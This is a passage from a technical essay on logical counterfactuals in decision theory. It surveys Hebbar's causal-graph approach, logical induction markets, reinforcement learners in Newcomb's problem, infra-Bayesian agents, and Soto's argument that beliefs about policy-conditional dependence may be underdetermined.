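Forgetting downstream facts doesn't make the agent fully updateless. In *logical counterfactual mugging*, the predictor uses a logical fact instead of a coin flip, such as whether a remote digit of pi is even. The digit isn't downstream of the agent's choice, so she doesn't forget it, and once she knows she has lost, she refuses to pay. Hebbar would have to add a separate commitment to choose according to the logical beliefs she held earlier.

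His final formulation also forbids any updating on observations, for a reason unrelated to the hitchhiker. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake someone once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier awakening. On one popular view, she should think tails twice as likely as heads because it brings more awakenings. If she also reasons that her decision to bet on tails is made at both awakenings, she counts the second one twice and accepts odds of 4 to 1. Hebbar thinks functional agents have this problem by default, and never updating avoids it. But an agent who never updated on seeing the city has no observation to forget, so the forgetting matters for her only if she has *deduced* something downstream of her choice, such as that the driver's program returns "rescue".

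### Where the graph might come from

The agent's own beliefs are the most obvious source. An agent who is uncertain about logic needs a world-model that assigns a probability to each combination of logical facts, like the table with the bug. Hebbar suggests that she check this joint distribution for independence and draw a graph that fits it. This works only while she is unsure of the facts. If she is already certain that S returns "one-box", learning it again changes nothing, so S's output is independent of everything else and has no arrows. She has to recover a state in which she didn't know the output, without losing what she knows about how it relates to other facts. Hebbar has no specific method for this, but mentions going back to a past state or somehow erasing the arguments that led to the conclusion.

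The joint distribution also has to be good. In the example, the correlation came from the agent's existing belief that the predictor's program runs S. The graph gave the correlation a direction but couldn't have supplied it.

A *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements and revises them in steps, would at least make "going back" precise. The agent could return to a step at which S's output was still uncertain and use the joint distribution from that step. Hebbar doesn't explain how to choose the step, and sometimes there may be no suitable one. Suppose the inductor learns at step 100 that the predictor runs S, and at step 200 that S returns "one-box". Between those steps, it treats the output and the prediction as correlated. But if it learns these facts in the opposite order, its probabilities may not reflect the connection before step 100, and afterwards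 it is certain of the output.

Hebbar's other suggestion is a way to draw the graph without forgetting. It uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a string. Two strings share information if one program that prints both can be shorter than two separate programs combined. Hebbar applies this idea to proofs. If the shortest proof of one fact takes 1,000 bits, the shortest proof of another takes 1,200, and the shortest proof of both takes 1,500, they share 700 bits. Loosely, a proof of the first helps in writing a proof of the second. If the predictor runs S, a proof of what S returns and a proof of what she predicts will both include the steps of S's computation. Since people are often confident of things they can't prove, Hebbar would extend the measure to *heuristic arguments*, which support a statement without proving it.

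So the agent can measure how much the arguments for two facts share, even if she already knows both facts. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so she would have to estimate it. Hebbar also wants to check that the resulting graphs match his intuitions about logical causes.

The measure also can't represent negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely. When a reader raised this in the comments on *Operationalizing FDT*, the answer was that a proof of one fact can't make another harder to prove, because one can always write the two proofs one after the other. The measure therefore can't distinguish an accurate predictor from one who runs S and always predicts the opposite. Both share S's computation, but p is 1 and q is 0 for the first, and the reverse for the second. Even with the right arrows, an agent who is certain that S returns "one-box" has no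 conditional probability for what happens if it returns "two-box". Shared arguments might give her the graph without any forgetting, but the do-operator also needs probabilities.

### Different graphs for the same beliefs

Independence doesn't always determine the direction of an arrow. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* gives an example where recessions lead to burglaries and burglaries set off alarms. All three are correlated, but recessions and alarms are independent given whether there was a burglary. The same pattern would appear if alarms caused burglaries and burglaries caused recessions, or if burglaries caused both of the others. With only two facts, any correlation fits an arrow in either direction. If the facts are S's output and the prediction, the arrow's direction determines whether the agent takes one box or two.

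Hebbar anticipates this objection and gives two replies. The first is that the rules of conditional independence are the only part of causality he cares about. The second is that real causal graphs are rich enough to settle most cases, because if X doesn't cause Y, there is probably some other fact whose relation to them proves it. The first reply is weaker, since two graphs that recommend different actions differ in a way the agent ought to care about, even if her beliefs can't distinguish them. The example with the bug supports the second reply, because one extra fact was enough to exclude an arrow from the prediction to the output.

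It is less clear how often such a fact will be available. *A simple rule for causation* allows an exception for causal paths that cancel out, as when a perfect thermostat makes a room's later temperature independent of its earlier one. An exact cancellation has probability zero if the numbers in a graph are drawn at random from a continuous range. That may not hold for beliefs about logic, because an ignorant agent tends to treat unknown facts as equally likely to be true or false. Suppose the predictor's bug *reversed* the prediction instead of always producing "two-box". Since S is equally likely to return either answer, both predictions would also be equally likely, with or without the bug. The bug would look unrelated to the prediction, and the table would be the same if the output and the prediction swapped places, so it couldn't show which way the arrow between them points.

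An infallible predictor causes similar trouble. If the agent is sure that the prediction matches S's output, everything related to one is related to the other. She could treat the two as a single fact, which seems natural if the predictor runs S. But if a lesion always makes people smoke and nobody without it smokes, she could also treat the lesion and smoking as a single fact, and she would then give up smoking for no benefit. Hebbar finds the smoking lesion "extremely confusing" and takes no position on it.

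### Logical XOR blackmail

Hebbar tests his two paying operators on a version of XOR blackmail without a letter. Very early in life, before she has heard of updatelessness, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Hebbar asks whether she should burn the money when, in her graph, burning it isn't upstream of dying.

If she conditions on burning the money, she concludes that she will live, which is well worth $10. If she cuts the arrows leading into her choice and forgets the facts downstream of it, her chance of dying is the same either way, so she keeps the $10. According to Hebbar, an agent who forgets the downstream facts but keeps the incoming arrows burns the money.

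This last verdict depends on how the graph represents the proof. In the example about powers of 3 and 5, the general statement was an effect of the particular facts that make it true. By the same reasoning, "exactly one of these two things will happen" is an effect of whether she burns the money. An agent who forgets everything downstream of her choice should forget that statement too. She would then burn the money only if something further upstream connected her choice with her death, and nothing in the story does.

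An updateless agent could refuse in the original XOR blackmail because she compared policies before any letter arrived. Here the agent already had the proof when she first heard of updatelessness. She might still refuse because she would have wanted to commit herself before finding the proof, or because burning money doesn't cause anyone to live. She might also reject the story, since an agent who never updates on observations can't learn the statement from a trustworthy predictor and has to deduce it by logic alone. Hebbar finds it hard to imagine how she could do that unless burning the money did affect whether she died. He is very unsure whether his intuitions are evidential or causal, so he doesn't choose an operator based on this case.

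### Starting from a guess

In Hebbar's full procedure, the agent writes down an intuitive guess at the graph, compares it with the conditional independences in her beliefs, and revises it until they match. Where she already knows too much, she goes back to earlier beliefs or uses shared arguments instead. Hebbar says that a proper formalization would eliminate the initial guess, but that this version is closer to how he would analyse a problem himself.

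This improves on taking G as given, because the agent can now discover that her graph is wrong. But she checks it against her own beliefs, not against the predictor. If she wrongly believes that the prediction is independent of her choice, a graph with no arrow between them fits that belief, and the procedure gives her no reason to revise the graph.

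## Learning the dependence from experience

An agent who meets the same kind of problem many times can record what she did and what was in the box each time, then adjust p and q to fit, even if she doesn't know why the two are correlated. This approach needs repetition because a single Newcomb's problem never tests her belief about the option she rejects. It also needs a way to learn about logical facts, since she wants to know how the output of one program varies with the output of another.

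### A market in logical statements

The most developed account of such learning is logical induction. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a reasoner who gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about what programs return, and revises these probabilities each day. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market, which works as follows:

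1. A slow program publishes theorems. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
2. The reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents expresses a probability of 30%.
3. Traders, which are themselves programs, read all the prices so far and place orders. The reasoner has to buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader can compute for longer each day, but its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.
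4. Each day, one values a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the published theorems still allow.

A trader *exploits* the market if these valuations, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exists. A reasoner that keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever is not a logical inductor, because a trader who buys one share a day risks 50 cents a day only until the theorem appears, and from then on is certain to gain 50 cents a day.

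A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose a share of one sentence costs 20 cents, a share of another costs 30 cents, and a theorem states that at least one of the two sentences is true. Buying one share of each costs 50 cents, and together they are worth at least $1. So prices have to reflect the logical relations between sentences as well as the truth of each one.

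Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by building one. Their algorithm lists all the traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into a single trader, giving less weight to those later in the list. Every day it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders' orders must change continuously with prices. Otherwise, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders would buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, calls the method a partial solution.

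A logical inductor can detect a pattern long before anyone proves the individual cases. For large n, it will eventually price "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at about 10 cents, if the digits really are hard to predict. Now suppose the agent faces a new predictor program every round, and each one provably returns the same answer as the agent's own program. If a fast program can list these equivalences, the prices of "I one-box in round n" and "the predictor in round n expects one-boxing" will eventually stay close together, even while both programs are too slow to run. The inductor thus learns a correlation between two computations without a diagram. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, and no program can calculate, for every theorem, how long its price will take to approach $1.

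### The price of an action not taken

The agent gets p from these prices by dividing the price of "I one-box and the box is full" by the price of "I one-box". If the prices are 39.6 cents and 40 cents, p is 0.99. The agent finds q the same way and takes the better option.

This fails when she is sure of what she will do. If the price of "I one-box" is zero, Garrabrant and colleagues set every price conditional on it to 1, including the prices of both "the box is full" and "the box is empty". They do this partly for convenience and partly because anything follows from a contradiction. They also prove that the prices conditional on a sentence form a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added as an axiom, but if the sentence is false, the enlarged theory is inconsistent and the result gives no useful guarantee.

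Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor to give sensible answers about what would follow if a statement were false, as long as the statement is still an open question. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a certain unusual kind. The theorem was proved a year later, and as a matter of logic its falsity now implies that 1 = 2. An inductor's beliefs from before the proof are likely to resemble the mathematician's answer from 1993, but Garrabrant and colleagues have not proved this, and they list the treatment of such conditionals among their open problems.

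This problem can arise even when no price is zero. Suppose p is 0.01 and should be 0.99. A trader who notices can buy one share of "I one-box and the box is full" and sell 0.01 shares of "I one-box", at no net cost. If the agent one-boxes and the box is full, the trader gains 99 cents. If she one-boxes and the box is empty, the trader loses 1 cent. If she two-boxes, the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. So if the agent one-boxes only a few times in her life, the trader can win only a limited amount, and the bad price can last forever.

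Knowing that the prediction matches her choice doesn't determine p either. It brings the price of "I one-box and the box is empty" close to zero, but if she hardly ever one-boxes, the price of "I one-box" is also close to zero, and p depends on the ratio of the two. With prices of 0.009 cents and 0.01 cents, the chance of an empty box given one-boxing is 90%, even though both prices look like those of a reasoner who understands the predictor perfectly.

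The logical induction criterion also doesn't guarantee good beliefs for any particular decision. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if all its prices on the 23rd day were changed to zero.

### What random trials teach

The usual remedy is to make the agent try every action by having her act at random in a small share of rounds. As long as no trader can tell which rounds these will be, the price of each action stays above zero, and a trader who spots a bad conditional price can profit from it repeatedly. This trading forces the conditional price to move until it matches the average outcome in the rounds where she takes that action.

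In Newcomb's problem, these averages can be badly misleading. Suppose the predictor always foresees the agent's deliberate choices but not her random ones, and so fills the box according to what the agent would normally do. In each block of 10,000 rounds, the agent keeps to one choice, except in 100 randomly placed rounds where she tries the other. After each block, she compares the average payoffs of the two actions and adopts the one with the higher average.

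| Usual choice | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Total for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $10,000,100,000 |
| Two-box | $0 | $1,000 | $9,900,000 |

The box is full throughout a block of one-boxing, including the 100 rounds where she two-boxes, and empty throughout a block of two-boxing, including the 100 rounds where she one-boxes. Two-boxing therefore earns $1,000 more per round in either block, so she switches to it after a block of one-boxing and stays with it after a block of two-boxing. Her income falls about a thousandfold, even though the comparison in her records supports her choice each time.

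The averages are accurate answers to the question a causal decision theorist would ask. A random trial changes what the agent does without changing what the predictor expects, so it is a physical version of Pearl's do(Act = a). A functional decision theorist would ask what happens if the agent's algorithm changes, and a random trial leaves the algorithm as it was. If the predictor could also foresee the random choices, the agent would find empty boxes when she two-boxed and full ones when she one-boxed, and she would learn to one-box. What she learns from the trials therefore depends on whether the predictor can foresee her random choices, which is a fact about the dependence she was trying to discover.

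An agent can explore without a source of randomness by refusing any action that she is nearly certain to take, much as agents with the chicken rule do. This causes its own problem when both boxes are transparent. Suppose a perfect predictor simulates the agent in front of two full boxes, and fills box B for the real agent only if the simulated one takes just that box. When the simulated agent sees that box B is full, she becomes almost certain that she will one-box, so the rule makes her two-box. The predictor therefore leaves box B empty for the real agent.

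### Learners that value actions

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem in the table is general. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The paper studies a common kind of learner, which estimates the value of each action, adjusts the estimate after every reward, and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. Textbook theory assumes that the environment reacts only to the learner's actions. Bell and colleagues let it also react to the learner's policy, which may assign a probability to each action.

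Their example of a real case is a self-driving car. Suppose that in a trial, the car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving leads to fewer accidents, so it looks better. Once the company sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars, and careful driving works less well than it did in the trial.

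In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability x with which the learner one-boxes, but not the outcome of each draw. With probability x, she predicts one-boxing. One-boxing then pays 10 and two-boxing pays 15. Otherwise, one-boxing pays 0 and two-boxing pays 5. On average,

- one-boxing pays 10x
- two-boxing pays 15x + 5(1 − x) = 10x + 5
- the whole policy pays x × 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5x + 5

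Two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing for any fixed x, but the policy as a whole does best at x = 1, where it yields 10 instead of 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the policy uses is the best one available given that the agent has that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If the learner settled on one-boxing, its estimates would approach 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing, so it would switch. If it settled on two-boxing, they would approach 0 and 5, so it would stay. Two-boxing is therefore the only policy it can settle on.

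Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that always gives most of its probability to whichever action looks best can't adopt that policy, so its own policy keeps changing. Bell and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who used the learner's own policy, with a penalty for losing ten times the reward for winning. The learner swung between the three moves, and the swings grew longer over time. They suspect the swings never die out but haven't proved it.

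An agent can still earn well without settling on one-boxing. Suppose the agent from the table finishes her first block, decides to two-box, and then reconsiders after every round using all her past results. The first time she deliberately two-boxes, she finds the opaque box empty. Her average for two-boxing drops from $1,001,000 to about $991,000, so she goes back to one-boxing. She won't deliberately two-box again until that average rises above $1,000,000, which will take about 900 more random trials over about 90,000 rounds. She one-boxes nearly all the time but never settles on it, because her average for two-boxing combines random trials the predictor didn't foresee with deliberate choices the predictor did foresee. Bell and colleagues' results on how often a learner takes each action in the long run don't rule out this pattern.

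*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that basic learners found the action with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The two papers may have used different predictors. As Bell and colleagues note, if the predictor foresees each action with a fixed accuracy and the learner can't randomize unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which one-boxing brings a higher reward.

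### Learners that value policies

A learner could instead record how well each *policy* does. It would average about 9.5 a round over a long stretch at x = 0.9 and about 5.5 over a long stretch at x = 0.1, so it would learn to one-box more. Bell and colleagues report that most earlier work on learning in such problems used learners of this kind, which usually settle on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider.

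This comes closest to learning a policy-conditional belief directly, but the agent has to adopt each policy long enough for predictors to respond to it, and the predictors have to keep responding in the same way. There are also far more policies than actions. Bell and colleagues mention work on predicting the value of an untried policy from policies a program has already tried, but say it remains to be seen how practical this is.

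*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops the requirement that the agent have correct beliefs about every option. Instead, an agent with logical uncertainty must test every efficiently computable hypothesis about rewards infinitely often and follow those that lead to the rewards they predict.

In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis might be "two-box and get $1,001,000", and another "one-box and get $1,000,000". If the predictor foresees the tests, the two-boxing promise fails every time and the one-boxing promise holds. The agent judges a promise only by what she received when she acted on it, so she never has to ask what would happen if her program returned something else. If the predictor can't foresee isolated tests, the two-boxing promise holds in the tests but fails once the agent starts to rely on it.

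The theory allows many outcomes when several such agents interact. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem* about the strategies these agents can converge to. In game theory, folk theorems typically show that repeated play can sustain a wide range of outcomes, often including both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Two agents in the same kind of dilemma could therefore learn very different things from experience about what follows from cooperating.

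### When an updateless agent should stop learning

All of these methods revise beliefs in response to new information, but an updateless agent is supposed to choose by the beliefs she held before receiving it. With an ordinary coin, she can do both by learning all she can about the predictor and choosing a policy before anyone tosses the coin.

The logical version of counterfactual mugging makes this hard. Suppose the predictor asks for the $100 if the millionth digit of pi is even, and may pay out the $10,000 if it is odd. Let e be the agent's probability that the digit is even, and let p and q be her probabilities that the predictor expects payment, given a policy of paying and of refusing. Then a policy of paying is better than one of refusing by

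(1 − e) × 10,000 × (p − q) − e × 100.

The answer depends on when she chooses her policy:

| What she has worked out | e | p − q | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the predictor or the digit | 0.5 | 0 | −$50 |
| That the predictor is 99% accurate | 0.5 | 0.98 | $4,850 |
| Also that the digit is very probably even | 0.99 | 0.98 | −$1 |
| Also that the digit is certainly even | 1 | 0.98 | −$100 |

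She pays only if she chooses after learning about the predictor and before learning much about the digit. But the digit is a fact about what a program returns, and the predictor's accuracy is partly such a fact too. An agent who thinks long enough to discover one may well discover the other along the way, and logical induction doesn't specify when she should stop. Someone who writes an agent's program while the digit seems equally likely to be odd or even would want the agent to pay later, even after it has proved that the digit is even. By then, the agent will see the request as a demand for $100 because of a mathematical fact that could not have been otherwise.

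It is also unclear what the predictor is predicting. If the digit is odd, an agent who checks it will find that it is odd. To decide whether to pay the agent, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done after correctly verifying that the digit was even, which is another logical counterfactual. One suggestion is that the predictor should compare proofs. If "if the digit is even, the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", the predictor concludes that the agent would have paid. But a very short proof that the digit is odd would give both statements short proofs, whatever the agent is like.

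The difficulty disappears if the predictor tosses a real coin to decide whether the agent pays on "even" or on "odd". The agent can then know every digit of pi and still choose a policy before the toss, when the odds are 50:50. So the conflict comes from being updateless about *logic*, not from the use of pi.

### What a policy table leaves out

*UDT1.01*, a version of updateless decision theory from 2024, starts from a more general form of this conflict. To choose between policies, which are tables of observations and actions, the agent has to compute things such as the expected utility of each action, the chance of rain, or how much her conduct in a war would affect the chance of war breaking out. These results influence what she does, as observations do, but the tables have no entries for them.

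She could add the results of her computations to the table, which would then need one row for "I compute that this action raises my utility by 0.03" and another for "I compute that it lowers my utility by 0.02". To fill in one row, she would have to know how her action there affects what happens in the other. Working that out takes further computation, whose results aren't in the table either. The table would also have too many entries to fill in. Ten yes-or-no observations produce 1,024 possible sequences and more than a million pairs of sequences where an action in one might affect the other.

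UDT1.01 plans only for observations from the environment. When one arrives, the agent uses whatever she has computed by then, including her estimates of how an action here would affect situations that didn't arise. She takes the action that seems best for her utility across all situations. In counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin, she would consider how paying affects the branch where the coin landed tails, and she would pay.

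UDT1.01's designer proved a kind of optimality for it. Whatever mixture of methods an agent uses to respond to an observation, adding a little UDT1.01 to the mixture does at least as well, by the agent's own estimates, as adding a little of any other method. The proof needs strong assumptions, and the designer couldn't simply use a logical inductor to supply the estimates. The theory also relies on the agent's opinions about how the environment reacts to a policy, rather than on an assumed fact, so the agent can use it to decide how to act on p and q as they change but not to find them.

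### Hypotheses about the response to a policy

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2020 theory of learning, makes the environment's response to the agent's policy part of the hypothesis that the agent is trying to learn. Each hypothesis is a *belief function*, which in simplified form takes a policy and returns a set of probability distributions over everything the agent might go on to do and observe. One such hypothesis, "the box matches my policy", returns a full box for one-boxing and an empty one for two-boxing. Another is "the box is full half the time whatever I do". The agent can therefore learn McAllister's M, which the programmer previously had to supply, and can be wrong about it.

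A hypothesis can return more than one distribution because the agent may have no basis for assigning probabilities, a situation economists call *Knightian uncertainty*. The agent then judges each policy by the distribution under which that policy does worst. If the agent in Newcomb's problem knows only that the predictor is at least 90% accurate, one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 in the worst case and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

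The sets also let her learn from a partial description of the world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters. The strongest guarantees for ordinary Bayesian learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. If the environment contains the agent herself and predictors as complex as she is, no hypothesis that she could compute with will describe it exactly. A partial description, such as "the box matches my policy", can still be true and useful without specifying how the predictor works.

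There is a way to express this hypothesis with environments that don't look at the agent's policy at all. Each environment has a fixed prediction built in, and gives the agent an unlimited reward if she ever contradicts it:

| | Prediction: one-box | Prediction: two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | Unlimited |
| Agent two-boxes | Unlimited | $1,000 |

An agent who looks only at the worst case ignores the unlimited rewards. She compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. The false predictions are still in the model, but they no longer affect her choice.

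The method works only if the agent's actions would reveal a false prediction. In the version with transparent boxes, the predictor fills box B only if the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. If the built-in prediction is "two-box", box B is empty, so an agent whose policy is to one-box on seeing it full never gets to contradict the prediction. If she takes both boxes when B is empty, her worst case is $1,000, the same as for an agent who would two-box on seeing it full, so she has no reason to prefer one-boxing. A small chance that box B is full by accident would give her a reason.

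Infra-Bayesian agents can also learn from observations and still act on their original plans. An ordinary Bayesian who observes heads discards the tails branch. Under the update rule that Aryal and colleagues describe, an infra-Bayesian agent keeps that branch's expected value as a fixed sum. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, where the agent starts with $100, a policy of paying has an expected value of $5,050 from tails and nothing from heads, while a policy of refusing has $50 from each. After seeing heads, the agent still compares $5,050 with $100, as it did before the toss, so it pays. The digit of pi is harder to handle, because the agent may calculate it before evaluating any hypothesis.

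Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner, for simple problems with finitely many outcomes. They report that it did better in the worst case than ordinary learners in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, and that it chose the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem.

That result depends on which hypotheses the designer gives the agent. If none of them links the prediction to her policy, she can't learn the link. If she has no opinion about p and q, so that each could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case is $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. She two-boxes, so she learns nothing about p, and her caution gives her no reason to find out more.

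## Whether there is a fact for these beliefs to match

Two agents who never one-box can disagree about p forever, because they can't learn whose estimate is closer by opening boxes. One of them is wrong only if p has a correct value, and people who work on these theories disagree about whether it does. Some think policy-conditional beliefs describe a real structure that the agent has to discover, while others think they describe only the reasoner's state.

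Someone who calls these beliefs subjective might be making any of three claims:

- *Dependence on information*: the right value of p for an agent depends on what she knows.
- *Underdetermination*: two agents could get all the feedback there will ever be, agree on everything it covers, and still differ about p.
- *Parity*: no value of p is better than any other.

Looking for a good value would be pointless only if no value were better than any other. The chance of rain depends on a forecaster's information, yet some forecasters are better than others. Nobody will ever find out what Julius Caesar ate on most mornings of his life, but he did eat something. So a belief can be better or worse than another even if it depends on information or no feedback will ever test it.

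### What a realist can point to

The realist's best example is an agent who has an exact copy. While she is unsure what she will do, any values other than p = 1 and q = 0 contradict what she can prove. The result can still seem like magic, since it lets her decide what appears on a whiteboard light-years away by writing on the one in front of her. *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, a set of comments addressed to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, attributes much of this feeling to a faulty framing. No signal has to pass between the whiteboards, as with the two distant calculators.

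Most predictors are not exact copies of the agent, and for them the realist needs logical dependence to have a direction. Hebbar's examples suggested that people can sometimes see this direction, as when facts about particular powers of 3 and 5 seem to produce the general statement about them. Some philosophers think that mathematical explanation has a similar structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron and colleagues analyse such explanation by asking what would be different if a mathematical fact were different, but other philosophers dispute this analysis. Even if the analysis is correct, it uses logical counterfactuals to account for explanation, so an agent can't use it to find out which logical counterfactuals are true.

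Suppose program F returns 4 and program G returns 5, so that G returns one more than F. If F returned 6 instead, G would return 7 if that rule stayed fixed, but 5 if G's output stayed fixed, which would make the rule false. A direction would have to settle which of the two stays fixed.

A commenter on *Counterfactuals thick and thin* proposes ranking logical sentences by simplicity and holding the simpler one fixed. This would give an answer whenever the ranking has no ties, though the commenter grants that it doesn't fully solve the problem. As with the simplicity prior, what counts as simple depends on the language. Another participant points out that logical induction, the best available account of logical uncertainty, supplies only a joint distribution, which doesn't specify what to hold fixed.

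### The cooperation game

Chris Leong, in *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, argues that logical counterfactuals are more about an agent's state of knowledge than about the physical state of the universe. In his game, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 10, and otherwise each gets 0. Player 1 is going to choose A. Before Player 2 chooses, someone tells her one of two things:

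- (a) she will inevitably make the same choice as Player 1, or
- (b) Player 1 will definitely choose A.

Let p be the probability that Player 1 chooses A, supposing Player 2 chooses A, and let q be the probability that Player 1 chooses A, supposing Player 2 chooses B. After hearing (a), Player 2 compares both players choosing A with both choosing B, so p is 1 and q is 0. After hearing (b), she treats Player 1's choice as fixed, so p and q are both 1. She chooses A in either case, which makes (a) and (b) both true. The players, payoffs and choices are the same whichever message she hears, but p − q is 1 after (a) and 0 after (b).

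If Player 2 reasons properly both times, policy-conditional beliefs depend on information. A realist can accept that and say that (a) describes only a match between two choices, which is weaker than dependence, as with the stone that happened to read "one-box". If Player 1 would choose A no matter what, the true value of q is 1, and a Player 2 who has heard only (a) is missing a relevant fact. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* makes a related point about agents who are unsure how strongly they are correlated. In some of its cases, the agents' disagreement is ordinary ignorance, since they can gather evidence that brings their estimates together, and they will pay for that evidence if it could show whether a deal is worth making.

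Leong's game, however, poses a problem for the comparison with rain. A forecaster who learns everything about tomorrow learns whether it rains. But if Player 2 hears both (a) and (b), A is the only choice compatible with what she knows, so she has no alternative to evaluate and the question of q's true value no longer arises. Leong concludes that, given precisely what happened, nothing else was possible, and that we should look for counterfactuals in the agent's knowledge.

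One commenter on the post objected that this assumes determinism, and whether the world is deterministic is a question for physicists. If more than one thing can really happen, then some alternatives are real and not just gaps in someone's knowledge. Another commenter replied with the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows fixed rules. A computer built inside the grid could hold a compressed description of the entire grid, including itself, but it would still need some way to make decisions, using only what it knew or could infer. This is a good reply for logical counterfactuals in particular, because even if physics involves chance, a deterministic program run correctly on the same input has only one possible output.

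### Soto's argument for underdetermination

The researcher Martín Soto argues that some disagreements would survive all possible feedback. He is mainly concerned with *evidential correlations*, an agent's beliefs that her own choice is evidence about what another process does, but he thinks the argument works just as well for someone who believes that some logical facts cause others. It runs roughly as follows:

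1. People can check mathematical predictions. If someone predicts what a program returns, or whether a conjecture is true, a run of the program or a proof may show that she was wrong.
2. An agent has a prediction for each output her program might return, but experience tests only the prediction for the output it does return.
3. Nobody can calculate the right answers for the rest either.
4. Two reasoners can be equally accurate about all the mathematics that anyone can check while representing it differently in their heads.
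5. What a reasoner believes about the suppositions that don't come true depends on how she represents mathematics.
6. So two reasoners can agree about everything checkable and disagree about what would have followed from a choice that neither of them made.

Soto supports the third premise by comparing physics with mathematics. We can calculate what would have happened had a quantum coin landed the other way by starting from that result and applying the laws of physics. But asking whether Fermat's last theorem would be true if the second digit of pi were 9 changes the mathematics we would use to calculate the answer. Someone who has seen a proof that a 9 there would make the theorem false will say it would be false, while someone who hasn't might give it a 50% chance of being true. According to Soto, there is no privileged answer to how much of mathematics we should hold fixed.

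He states the fourth premise in terms of *latent variables*, quantities in a model that nobody observes directly but that help predict what people observe. Let X be the mathematical facts that someone can check, and let L and L′ be the internal models that two reasoners use to predict X. A reasoner who is wrong about X will eventually find out, so good reasoners should come to agree about it. But this requires only that L and L′ carry much the same information about X, so the reasoners can still give different answers to a question outside X. For example, suppose program F returns 4 and program G returns 5. One reasoner might remember F's output and the rule that G's is one higher, while the other remembers both outputs. Both can tell you what each program returns and how far apart the outputs are, but if you ask what G would return if F returned 6, the first is likely to say 7 and the second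 5.

Soto explains where beliefs about these correlations come from by picturing a reasoner as a collection of heuristics that have survived because they predict real mathematics well, much as traders in a logical inductor survive by making profitable bets. While the reasoner is unsure what her program returns, she applies the same heuristics to every possibility, because she doesn't know which one is actual. Her beliefs about correlation are by-products of this process. The heuristics were selected for getting true mathematics right, not for what they imply about the possibilities that turn out false.

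The second premise can't establish the conclusion alone, because ordinary counterfactuals have the same gap. Fernandes observes in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* that they seem reasonably objective, and that people can be wrong about them and have evidence about them. Yet actual events don't directly settle them when the "if" part is false. People don't usually infer from this that there was no fact about whether an unstruck match would have lit. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which a realist will reject. She can say that if G's code calls F and adds one, then 7 is the right answer and 5 is a mistake, even though both reasoners know what G returns. Soto would presumably reply that both reasoners can also have read G's code, and that reading it doesn't oblige anyone to hold the code fixed instead of the output. The disagreement then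 shifts from feedback to whether the direction people seem to see in such cases is part of mathematics or part of how they store mathematics.

Soto doesn't treat these beliefs as arbitrary, since the prediction that comes true does get checked, and the heuristic behind it improves or loses influence, which affects what it implies elsewhere. Very capable reasoners might still disagree to some degree. But if a small set of heuristics is the most efficient way to predict mathematics up to some level of complexity, they might all share it, and would then agree about correlations too. Soto expects this for simple cases, such as the belief that a near-copy will do the same as oneself. He is less sure about more complex programs, because the number of possible interactions between programs may grow much faster than the number of observations, leaving fewer checks for each belief. He puts the chance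 that superintelligent systems would fail to coordinate for this reason at 20%, assuming that they cared only about coordinating, and says this estimate relies on intuition.

### Alice, Bob and the commitment

Soto illustrates the harm such disagreement can do with two agents, Alice and Bob, who play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. Their programs are about equally complex, so neither agent can run the other's. They have to rely on partial clues, such as a similar logical structure or the same training method.

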